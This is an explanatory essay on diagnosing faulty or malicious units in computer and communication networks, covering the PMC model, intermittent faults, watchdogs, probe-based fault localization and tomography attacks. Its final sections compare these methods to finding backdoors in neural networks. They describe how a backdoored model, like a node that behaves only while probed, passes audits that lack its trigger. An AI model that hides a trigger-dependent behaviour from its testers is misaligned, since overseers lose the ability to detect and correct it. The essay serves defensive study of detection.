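*On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966) divides a computer system into units that can each test some of the others. Each test ends in a pass or a fail, and the complete set of results is the system's syndrome. A healthy unit always reports the correct result, but a faulty unit may report anything, so it can pass another faulty unit or fail a healthy one.

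After the work appeared in a journal in 1967, this became known as the PMC model, from the authors' initials. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022) notes that the model's faults correspond to what computer scientists now call Byzantine faults, in which a faulty part may behave in any way.

A system is t-diagnosable if anyone who sees the syndrome can always identify every faulty unit, as long as there are no more than t of them. Preparata and colleagues proved that this has two requirements:

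1. **The system has at least 2t + 1 units.** A smaller system could split into two groups of at most t units, where each group passes its own members and fails the other group. The results would be the same whichever group was faulty.
2. **At least t other units test each unit.** Suppose fewer than t units test unit U, and all of them are faulty. No healthy unit tests U, so the results can be the same whether or not U is faulty too. Both possibilities stay within the limit of t faults.

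### Why mutual tests cause trouble

Meeting both requirements isn't always enough. For example, a network might have three units, at most one of them faulty. A and B test each other, and A also tests C, so every unit has a tester. If A and B each report that the other is faulty, and A reports that C is working, the faulty unit could be either A or B.

Hakimi and Amin (1974) proved in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* that the requirements are sufficient if no two units test each other. A rule in *IFDA* (2025), a paper on diagnosing multiprocessor networks, helps explain why. An investigator can tell two possible sets of faulty units apart if and only if some unit outside both sets tests a unit that belongs to exactly one of them. That tester is healthy in either case, so its report shows which set is faulty.

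Now suppose an investigator can't tell two particular sets apart. Let d be the number of units in exactly one of the sets, and c the number in both. Each set has at most t units, so d + 2c is at most 2t. By the rule, every test of the d units must come from inside the two sets. The d units receive at least dt tests, since each has at least t testers. The c shared units can carry out at most cd of these. The d units form d(d − 1)/2 pairs, and if no two units test each other, each pair accounts for at most one test. Therefore

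dt ≤ cd + d(d − 1)/2

Dividing by d and doubling gives 2t ≤ 2c + d − 1. But 2c + d is at most 2t, so the right-hand side is at most 2t − 1, a contradiction. Therefore, no such pair of sets exists. If two nodes could test each other, each pair could account for two tests, and this argument would no longer give a contradiction.

### Five units in a ring

For example, five units, A to E, could form a ring in which each unit tests the next two. Every unit would then have two testers and no two units would test each other, so an investigator could identify up to two faulty units.

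Suppose B and D are faulty. A, C and E report the truth. B wrongly fails C and covers for D, while D wrongly fails both of the units it tests:

| Tester | Report on the next unit | Report on the one after |
|---|---|---|
| A | B fails | C passes |
| B | C fails | D passes |
| C | D fails | E passes |
| D | E fails | A fails |
| E | A passes | B fails |

To identify the faulty units, the investigator can look for a loop of passes. Here, A passes C, C passes E, and E passes A. If any of these three is healthy, its report is true, so the next one in the loop is healthy too, and so is the one after that. The three are therefore either all healthy or all faulty. Three faults would exceed the limit, so all three are healthy and their reports are true. A and E fail B, and C fails D, so B and D are faulty.

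Counting accusations wouldn't have identified D as faulty, because B has two fails and every other unit, including D, has exactly one.

If the faulty units are neighbours, such as B and C, the healthy units don't form a loop, because A tests only B and C. But D passes E and A, and E passes A. If A were faulty, D and E would have to be faulty too, making three faulty units. So A must be healthy, and it fails both B and C.

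Suppose instead that three units, A, C and E, are faulty. The healthy units, B and D, would give the reports in the table: B fails C and passes D, and D fails E and A. The faulty units can report anything, including what the table shows. An investigator who still assumed at most two faults would clear the three faulty units and blame the two healthy ones, and could not detect the mistake from the results.

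### Finding one faulty unit at a time

Preparata and colleagues also considered the easier goal of identifying at least one faulty unit, replacing it and testing again. This takes fewer tests. In a ring of five units with up to two faults, each unit needs to test only the next one, which reduces the number of tests from ten to five.

For example, suppose A and B are faulty. C passes D, D passes E, and E fails A. If A were healthy, E would be faulty for failing A, D for passing E, and C for passing D. That would make three faults, more than the two allowed, so A must be faulty. The investigator can't yet judge B, because only A tested it.

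Larger rings of this kind need more than the minimum number of units. A ring that handles six faults needs 17 units instead of 13, but each unit still has one tester instead of six.

### Faults that come and go

In the PMC model, a healthy tester always notices a fault. *Diagnosable Systems for Intermittent Faults* (Mallela and Masson, 1978) deals with faults that appear only some of the time. A test is a series of stimuli (Masson, 1980, *Intermittent/Transient Faults in Computer Systems*), and a faulty unit will pass if it works normally while the tester applies them. Intermittent faults are the closest match in this theory to a backdoor, which affects the output only on some inputs.

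Masson illustrates the difficulty with an example in which seven units each test the next three. If units 1, 2 and 3 are permanently faulty, only the nine reports they make are unpredictable. This allows 2⁹ = 512 possible syndromes (complete sets of reports), and an investigator can identify the faults from any of them. If the faults in units 1 and 2 are intermittent, the five reports that healthy units make about them are also unpredictable. This raises the number of possible syndromes to 2¹⁴ = 16,384, about 95% of which are useless for diagnosis.

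Nikolova (1991), in *System-Level Hybrid Fault Diagnosability with General Test Invalidation*, calls a diagnosis complete if it names every faulty unit and correct if it names no healthy ones. With intermittent faults, the most anyone can guarantee is a correct diagnosis that may be incomplete. Mallela and Masson (1980), in *Diagnosis Without Repair for Hybrid Fault Situations*, found that when a system has both permanent and intermittent faults, only the intermittent ones make the diagnosis incomplete.

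When faults are intermittent, even a correct diagnosis can require more testers. In the ring of five, suppose A and B have intermittent faults. They work normally while other units test them, but malfunction when they test C and report that it is faulty. All the other tests pass. A permanent fault in C could produce the same results, so an investigator might blame C, which is healthy.

Mallela and Masson's condition rules this out. As *IFDA* states it, the condition requires that for any two separate groups of up to t units, units outside both groups test at least one member of each. The ring meets this condition for one fault but fails it for two because only A and B test C.

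The number of faults a network can handle is often only slightly lower when the faults are intermittent rather than permanent. A network that can identify t permanent faults can correctly diagnose at least 2t/3 intermittent ones, rounded down. *IFDA* proves that for one network of 1,024 processors, the limit falls from 19 to 18.

### How much does repeated testing help?

Investigators can repeat the tests and record a fail if a unit fails in any round. *IFDA* simulated this on the 1,024-processor network, with faulty units malfunctioning 80% of the time. The method never labelled a healthy unit faulty, and it found more of the faulty units with more rounds. *Intermittent Fault Diagnosability and Fault Diagnosis Algorithm for Irregular Diagnosable Network* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a model in which units compare their neighbours' outputs. On two real-world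 datasets, its method labelled no healthy units faulty and missed at most 1.94% of the faulty ones.

Much rarer faults are harder to catch. If a fault appears in a share p of tests, independently each time, the chance that it stays hidden through k tests is

(1 − p)ᵏ

If each test has an 80% chance of exposing a fault, the fault has a 0.8% chance of staying hidden through three tests. A fault that each test has only a one-in-a-million chance of exposing has a 90% chance of staying hidden through 100,000 tests. A planted fault could be harder still to find, because an attacker can choose a trigger that the tests never include, in which case more tests of the same kind would make no difference.

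Masson suggests that a unit whose fault almost never appears should perhaps stay in service, since removing it could harm the system more than the fault does. That makes sense for accidental hardware faults, but it would be dangerous for a planted fault because the attacker decides when it appears.

### Identifying almost all the corrupt nodes

Guaranteeing a complete list of corrupt nodes takes many tests in a large network. If 400 of 1,000 nodes might be corrupt, every node needs at least 400 testers. Alon, Mossel and Pemantle (2015) showed in *Corruption Detection on Networks* that identifying almost all the nodes can take far fewer tests. If most nodes are truthful, some networks allow this with a fixed maximum number of links per node, however large the network becomes. These networks have to be expanders, which roughly means that no large group of nodes has only a few links to the rest.

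*Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't* (2018) points out that corrupt nodes may gain by reporting each other as corrupt, because this can stop an investigator from identifying even one truthful node. Suppose nine nodes all test each other, and the investigator knows that exactly six are corrupt. If the six all vouch for each other and report the rest as corrupt, the investigator can identify the three truthful nodes because they form the smaller group. But the six can instead split into two groups of three, each vouching for its own members and reporting everyone else as corrupt. The investigator then sees three groups that behave identically and can't tell which is truthful.

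### Malicious nodes that alter the values they pass on

In many networks, nodes don't test each other directly, so an investigator has to infer misbehaviour from the values they send. Sundaram and Hadjicostis, in *Distributed Function Calculation via Linear Iterations in the Presence of Malicious Agents* (2008), studied a network in which every node starts with a number, such as a sensor reading, and wants to learn everyone else's. At each step, a node updates its value:

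new value = weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' old values + error

A node is honest if its error is zero at every step, and malicious otherwise. A malicious node's error can take any value, and malicious nodes can coordinate their errors.

An honest node records the values that it and its neighbours hold over time. If at most f nodes are malicious, the honest node can check each set of f nodes to see whether errors by that set alone could explain the values it recorded. Once it finds a set that fits, it can calculate all the starting values. The search can be long, since a network of 100 nodes has about 75 million sets of five.

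This works for almost any choice of weights if the network's connectivity is at least 2f + 1. Connectivity is the smallest number of nodes whose removal would split the network. The journal paper *Distributed function calculation via linear iterative strategies* (2011) states the condition in terms of paths that share no nodes except their two ends. If only 2f such paths connect two nodes that aren't neighbours, f malicious nodes can prevent one from learning anything about the other's value.

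In a simplified case with one malicious node and two paths, a reading might arrive as 5 by one path and 8 by the other, and the receiver can't tell which is right. With a third path, the two paths that avoid the malicious node deliver the same value, so the receiver can identify the correct reading. In the actual method, the values mix as they travel, so the receiver has to solve equations instead of taking the majority value.

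The node is guaranteed to recover the starting values, but not to identify exactly which nodes misbehaved. If fewer than f nodes are malicious, the set that fits will include some that aren't, because the search only considers sets of size f. The method also can't detect a node that reports a false starting value and then follows the rules. It assumes that each node sends the same value to all its neighbours, whereas a fully Byzantine node could send them different values. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) therefore calls the nodes in this type of problem "malicious, but not Byzantine".

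Recent work on Byzantine nodes also depends on visible misbehaviour. *GeoShield* (2025), a system for protecting networks that control physical equipment, counts a node as correct if everything other nodes can see it do is correct. This is reasonable when the aim is to prevent harm as it occurs, but a compromised node waiting for a trigger would count as correct until it visibly misbehaved.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) considers malicious nodes that misbehave only part of the time. All nodes send yes-or-no reports to a central computer, and the malicious ones reverse each report with a certain probability. The computer collects reports over many rounds, gives each node a reputation score, and ignores nodes that score too low. A node that reversed each report with a 1% probability would have a 61% chance of sending no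 false reports in 50 rounds, in which case its reports would give the computer no reason to exclude it.

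## How do networks find nodes that misbehave only on some traffic?

Data crosses a network in small units called packets, which each node on the path should pass on unchanged. A malicious node can forward almost all of them and drop or alter a few. This is more like a backdoor than a complete failure is, because the node handles most test traffic normally. Networks also lose packets through congestion and radio interference, so a missing packet doesn't prove that any node is malicious.

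### Neighbours that listen

*Mitigating Routing Misbehavior in Mobile Ad Hoc Networks* (Marti, Giuli and colleagues, 2000) proposed a "watchdog" for networks in which wireless devices relay each other's packets without a base station. After node A hands a packet to node B, A keeps a copy and listens for B to transmit it to the next node, C. If A hears nothing within a time limit, it counts a failure against B. Once the count passes a threshold, A reports B to the source of the traffic. A second program, the pathrater, then looks for routes that avoid B.

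The simulation had 50 moving nodes, up to 40% of which agreed to forward packets and then dropped all the data. With both programs running and extra searches for new routes, throughput (the share of data packets that arrived) rose by 17% when the nodes moved moderately and by 27% when they moved constantly. The ratio of routing transmissions to data transmissions also rose, from 9% to 17% with moderate movement and from 12% to 24% with constant movement.

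The simulated nodes dropped everything, so these results don't show how well a watchdog detects a node that drops only a few packets. Marti and colleagues list partial dropping among the watchdog's weaknesses, since it never reports a node that stays below the threshold. The threshold still limits the damage, because the node has to forward the rest of its packets.

Most of the other weaknesses arise because A can detect what B sends but not what C receives. B can transmit with a signal strong enough to reach A but too weak to reach C, or send when another signal will drown out the packet at C. If B and C are both malicious, B can forward packets to C and not report C for dropping them. Collisions at A cause the opposite problem, because A may miss a packet that B did forward.

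A malicious watchdog, A, could also accuse an innocent neighbour, B. Marti and colleagues argue that the source would notice, because it would still receive the destination's acknowledgements for packets that B had supposedly dropped. If A hid those acknowledgements, B would report A. This argument assumes that B is honest and that malicious nodes act alone.

Watchdogs also often reported well-behaved nodes by mistake. In simulations with no misbehaving nodes, they made an average of 111 false reports per run when the nodes moved constantly, and 39 when the nodes paused for a minute between moves. These reports barely reduced throughput, perhaps because many of the reported nodes had moved out of range or were in congested areas, and so were poor relays anyway. A false report therefore does little harm to packet delivery, but it's still an error if the aim is to identify misbehaving nodes.

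### Searching a path by halves

*An On-Demand Secure Routing Protocol Resilient to Byzantine Failures* (Awerbuch, Holmer and colleagues, 2002) describes a protocol that trusts only the source and the destination. The destination acknowledges every packet with a message that other nodes can't forge. The source tracks the share of recent packets that go unacknowledged, and registers a fault when this share reaches a threshold set slightly above the network's normal loss rate.

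The source then starts a binary search. Its packets now carry a list of nodes along the path, called probes, that must also send acknowledgements. If one probe acknowledges a packet and the next doesn't, the packet was lost somewhere between them. Whenever losses between two probes reach the threshold, the source adds another probe halfway between them.

Take a path of 16 hops, with the source as node 0, the destination as node 16, and a fault between nodes 11 and 12:

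| Fault | Where losses reach the threshold | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Between 0 and 16 | Add a probe at 8 |
| 2 | Between 8 and 16 | Add a probe at 12 |
| 3 | Between 8 and 12 | Add a probe at 10 |
| 4 | Between 10 and 12 | Add a probe at 11 |
| 5 | Between 11 and 12 | Blame this link |

Narrowing 16 links to one takes log₂ 16 = 4 halvings, and the fifth fault confirms the result. A path of 1,024 hops would need only ten.

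Each probe waits for the acknowledgement from the next probe and combines it with its own. If the probes sent their acknowledgements separately, a malicious node could drop those of one honest node and so move the blame to a distant part of the path.

The search can only narrow the fault to a link between two nodes, because the source sees the same acknowledgements whether node 11 drops packets instead of sending them to node 12 or node 12 receives them and doesn't acknowledge them. Node 12 could also acknowledge the packets before dropping them, and the search would then identify the link between 12 and 13. A malicious node can therefore control which of its own links the search identifies, but it can't make the search identify a link between two other nodes.

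This is enough for routing. The source doubles the faulty link's weight, which counts against the link when the source chooses paths, and lowers the weight after enough packets get through.

### A node that behaves during the test

*Protocols and Lower Bounds for Failure Localization in the Internet* (Barak, Goldberg and Xiao, 2009) describes how a node can escape this search. A node can see whether it is on the list of probes and drop packets only when it isn't. In the example, the search narrows the fault to the stretch between nodes 10 and 12. When the source adds node 11 as a probe, node 11 stops dropping packets, so the source never finds out which link is at fault.

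Node 11 can start dropping packets again once the source removes the extra probes, but the source waits before removing them. If the threshold is 1% and 50 packets were lost, the source keeps a new probe in place until at least 5,000 packets have arrived. Awerbuch and colleagues calculate that an attacker who alternates between dropping and forwarding packets can cause a loss rate of at most twice the threshold. The search therefore limits the damage even if it fails to locate the node.

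Standard tools for measuring networks have a more basic form of this weakness. Ping and traceroute send special test packets, and Goldberg, Xiao and colleagues point out in *Path-Quality Monitoring in the Presence of Adversaries* that a node can forward these promptly while mistreating other traffic. This can also happen by accident, when a misconfigured router drops large packets but forwards small test packets. Counting the packets that arrive doesn't solve the problem either, because a node can add a junk packet for every real one it drops.

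Their remedy is to use ordinary packets as tests and keep the choice secret. The source and destination share a key, which they use to turn the contents of each packet into a number that looks random. If the number falls in the lowest 1% of the range, for instance, the packet is a test and the destination must acknowledge it. Without the key, a node can't tell which packets are tests when it decides what to drop. The source then estimates

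failure rate = missing acknowledgements / (share tested × packets sent)

If the source sends a million packets, tests 1% of them and misses 300 acknowledgements, the estimate is 300 / 10,000 = 3%.

Another method from Goldberg and colleagues compares compact summaries of all the traffic at both ends, and needs only 250 to 600 bytes of storage to monitor billions of packets. *Secure Availability Monitoring Using Stealth Probes* describes a method that also hides its tests among ordinary data packets. Goldberg and colleagues consider that method secure, but it requires encrypting and authenticating all the traffic.

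Secret sampling makes the tests representative, but rare misbehaviour is still hard to detect. A node that dropped 100 packets out of 10 million would cause a loss rate of 0.001%, far below a threshold of, say, 1%. If the source tested 1% of the packets, it would on average test only one of the 100 that were dropped.

### What a secure search requires

Sampling between the two ends can show that a path is bad without showing where. Barak and colleagues defined what it would mean to locate the fault securely. Their attacker may control any set of nodes between the source and destination, knows those nodes' keys, and can add, drop or change packets. For a path with K nodes between its ends, and so K + 1 links, they set two thresholds: a loss rate β that must raise an alarm, and a lower rate α that allows for congestion. Over a long series of packets, two conditions must hold, each with a probability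 of at least 1 − δ:

1. If the attacker causes a loss rate above β, the source blames a link next to one of the attacker's nodes, or a link whose own loss rate is above α/(K + 1).
2. If every node follows the protocol and every link's loss rate is below α/(K + 1), the source raises no alarm.

The definition doesn't require the source to distinguish malice from congestion, because an attacker can always drop packets in a pattern that looks like congestion.

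A stricter version requires the source to locate the fault every time a packet goes missing. For this, Barak and colleagues make every node keep a record of each packet. If the destination's acknowledgement doesn't arrive, the source requests authenticated reports on that packet from all the nodes. A node can't escape detection by forwarding packets correctly only during the test, because the test begins after it has dropped the packet. However, storing a record of every packet takes too much storage for ordinary internet traffic.

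A protocol with lower overhead combines this idea with secret sampling. Each node estimates the loss rate between itself and the destination, and the source subtracts neighbouring estimates to get the loss rate of each link. Suppose the source estimates 2.1% and the three nodes along the path estimate 2.0%, 0.2% and 0.1%. The four links then have loss rates of 0.1%, 1.8%, 0.1% and 0.1%. The source flags any link whose loss rate is above (α + β) / (2(K + 1)), where K is the number of nodes between the source and the destination. With α = 0.4%, β = 2% and K = 3, this threshold is 0.3%, so the source flags only the second link.

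In this protocol, the destination sends all the acknowledgements. If each node sent its own, a malicious node could use timing to work out which node sent an acknowledgement, then drop only that node's acknowledgements to make that node appear to be misbehaving.

Barak and colleagues also proved that locating the faulty link requires every node after the first to share secret information with others on the path. Suppose node 5 shares no secret. Node 4 can then drop the packets, run its own imitation of node 5, and report in node 5's name that the link to node 6 is down. The source would see exactly the same thing if node 6 were malicious and had blocked that link, so it must blame the same link in both cases. No link touches both node 4 and node 6, so the source is wrong in at least one of them.

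They also proved that if any secure protocol of this kind exists, so do one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For practical protocols that locate every lost packet, they gave evidence that each node after the first must do cryptographic work. This requirement is demanding on the internet, where competing companies own the nodes and a core router has about two billionths of a second to handle each packet.

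### Working out link quality from the ends

Network tomography avoids asking the nodes in the middle for reports. Certain nodes, called monitors, send packets to each other and record how long they take. The operator knows which links each packet crossed and can solve for the delay on each link:

y = Rx

Here y lists the measured path delays, and x lists the unknown link delays. R is a table with a 1 wherever a path uses a link and a 0 elsewhere.

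This assumes that a link treats all paths alike, and a malicious node can break that assumption. Zhao, Lu and Wang, in *Measurement Integrity Attacks against Network Tomography*, give an example with four monitors, each joined to a central node by its own link. The operator measures four paths:

y₁ = x₁ + x₂

y₂ = x₁ + x₃

y₃ = x₁ + x₄

y₄ = x₂ + x₄

If every link takes 10 milliseconds (ms), every path takes 20 ms. Suppose the monitor on link 1 is malicious and adds 1,000 ms, but only to packets on the second path. The operator calculates x₁ = (y₁ + y₃ − y₄)/2 = 10 ms, so link 1 looks normal. The operator then calculates x₃ = 1,020 − 10 = 1,010 ms and wrongly blames link 3 for the delay.

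The operator can't detect this from the four measurements, because four equations with four unknowns always fit perfectly. Measuring a fifth path, from monitor 3 to monitor 4, would expose the problem. According to the solution, that path should take 1,010 + 10 = 1,020 ms, but it would actually take 20 ms.

Zhao and colleagues turn this into a general check. They calculate the link delays, use them to predict the path delays, and compare the predictions with the measurements. The check can reveal the attack unless malicious nodes are on every measured path through the innocent link or there are only as many paths as links. In simulations, it detected every attack in which the malicious nodes missed at least one of these paths and none in which they covered them all, and it raised no false alarms. But the attacks were fairly conspicuous. Normal links took 1 to 20 ms, while an attack counted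 as successful only if it made an innocent link appear to take over 800 ms. The alarm threshold was 200 ms, so an attacker who added much smaller delays might escape detection.

Attacks on a chosen link succeeded more often when malicious nodes were on more of the measured paths. On a map of a real internet provider's network, with 108 nodes and 152 links, the success rate was 28% when malicious nodes were on 70% of those paths and 67% when they were on 80%.

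A failed check shows that something is wrong but not which node is responsible. To locate a malicious link, the operator needs several paths that share only that link. Some of these paths must cross an innocent link that the attacker is trying to frame, and others must avoid it. In simulations, the operator couldn't always locate the malicious link even when every node was a monitor.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A fault diagnosis method to defend scapegoating attack in network tomography*, describe the ideal defence as adding enough paths to determine the quality of every link, but note that this is very expensive. In the four-link example, the operator could already calculate a value for every link and still blamed the wrong one, so the extra paths also have to provide a way to check the calculated values.

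### Are heads and MLP blocks like network nodes?

None of this work concerns neural networks, so the following comparison is an analogy. An attention head or MLP block would correspond to a node, and the paths that carry one component's output to another would correspond to links.

The clearest similarity is that a test has to include the condition that sets off the misbehaviour. Node 11 looked healthy whenever it was a probe, as a backdoored model does whenever the trigger is absent. Secret sampling works for networks because the packets that a node mistreats are part of the ordinary traffic, but an auditor's prompts before a model's release probably don't include the trigger. After release, an attacker has to send the trigger to use the backdoor. If the developer records all prompts, as the nodes record packets in the strict protocol, investigators could trace a harmful answer to the triggered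 prompt they need for patching.

A clean test result is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor, and the test would catch it one time in 20. If the model passes, the chance falls only to about 9.5% (0.095 / 0.995). Loss thresholds are also less reassuring here than in networks, because a network can tolerate losing 1% of its packets, whereas a single use of a backdoor may do serious harm.

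Causal interventions can also trace a backdoor to a connection between parts of a neural network. If patching the path from attention head A to head B stops the backdoor, the poisoning may have changed A's output, how B responds to it, or both. If a clean copy of the model exists, patching from it can help distinguish these possibilities.

Ablation studies, like tomography, infer what each part does from its effect on the output. They can use a similar check, comparing the effect of removing two heads together with the sum of their separate effects. If these differ, as they do when the heads are redundant, the separate scores don't describe how the heads work together. As in tomography, the mismatch doesn't show which score is misleading.

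Binary search is less useful here. A packet has to cross every link on its path, but the residual stream can carry a signal past any head, and many heads can add to that signal. Searching the layers this way could show roughly which layer the trigger's signal reaches a particular position at, but not which heads brought it there. Even the layer it finds might depend on the control input, as it did for the French switch.

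In other ways, neural networks are much easier to investigate. An analyst with access to the model can read every activation directly, so there is no equivalent of a forged report, and the proof that nodes need secret keys doesn't apply. The analyst can also overwrite any activation, which an operator at the edge of a network can't do to a node in the middle. Accurate readings can still mislead, as when the language probes on the French switch read the activations correctly but missed the trigger's signal.

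The model's weights also stay fixed during the test. Node 11 could change its behaviour once it detected a probe, but recording a head's activations doesn't affect what the head computes. Overwriting those activations can change what later layers do, including through self-repair. However, the same intervention on the same input should produce the same response each time, so researchers can repeat it and study the effect.

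Finally, heads have no separate owners or secrets, and training adjusts them all together. There is therefore no reason to assume that most of them are reliable or that at most t are faulty, as the theory of system-level diagnosis does. A network can also easily route packets around a suspect link, whereas a model may need a suspect head to process ordinary text.
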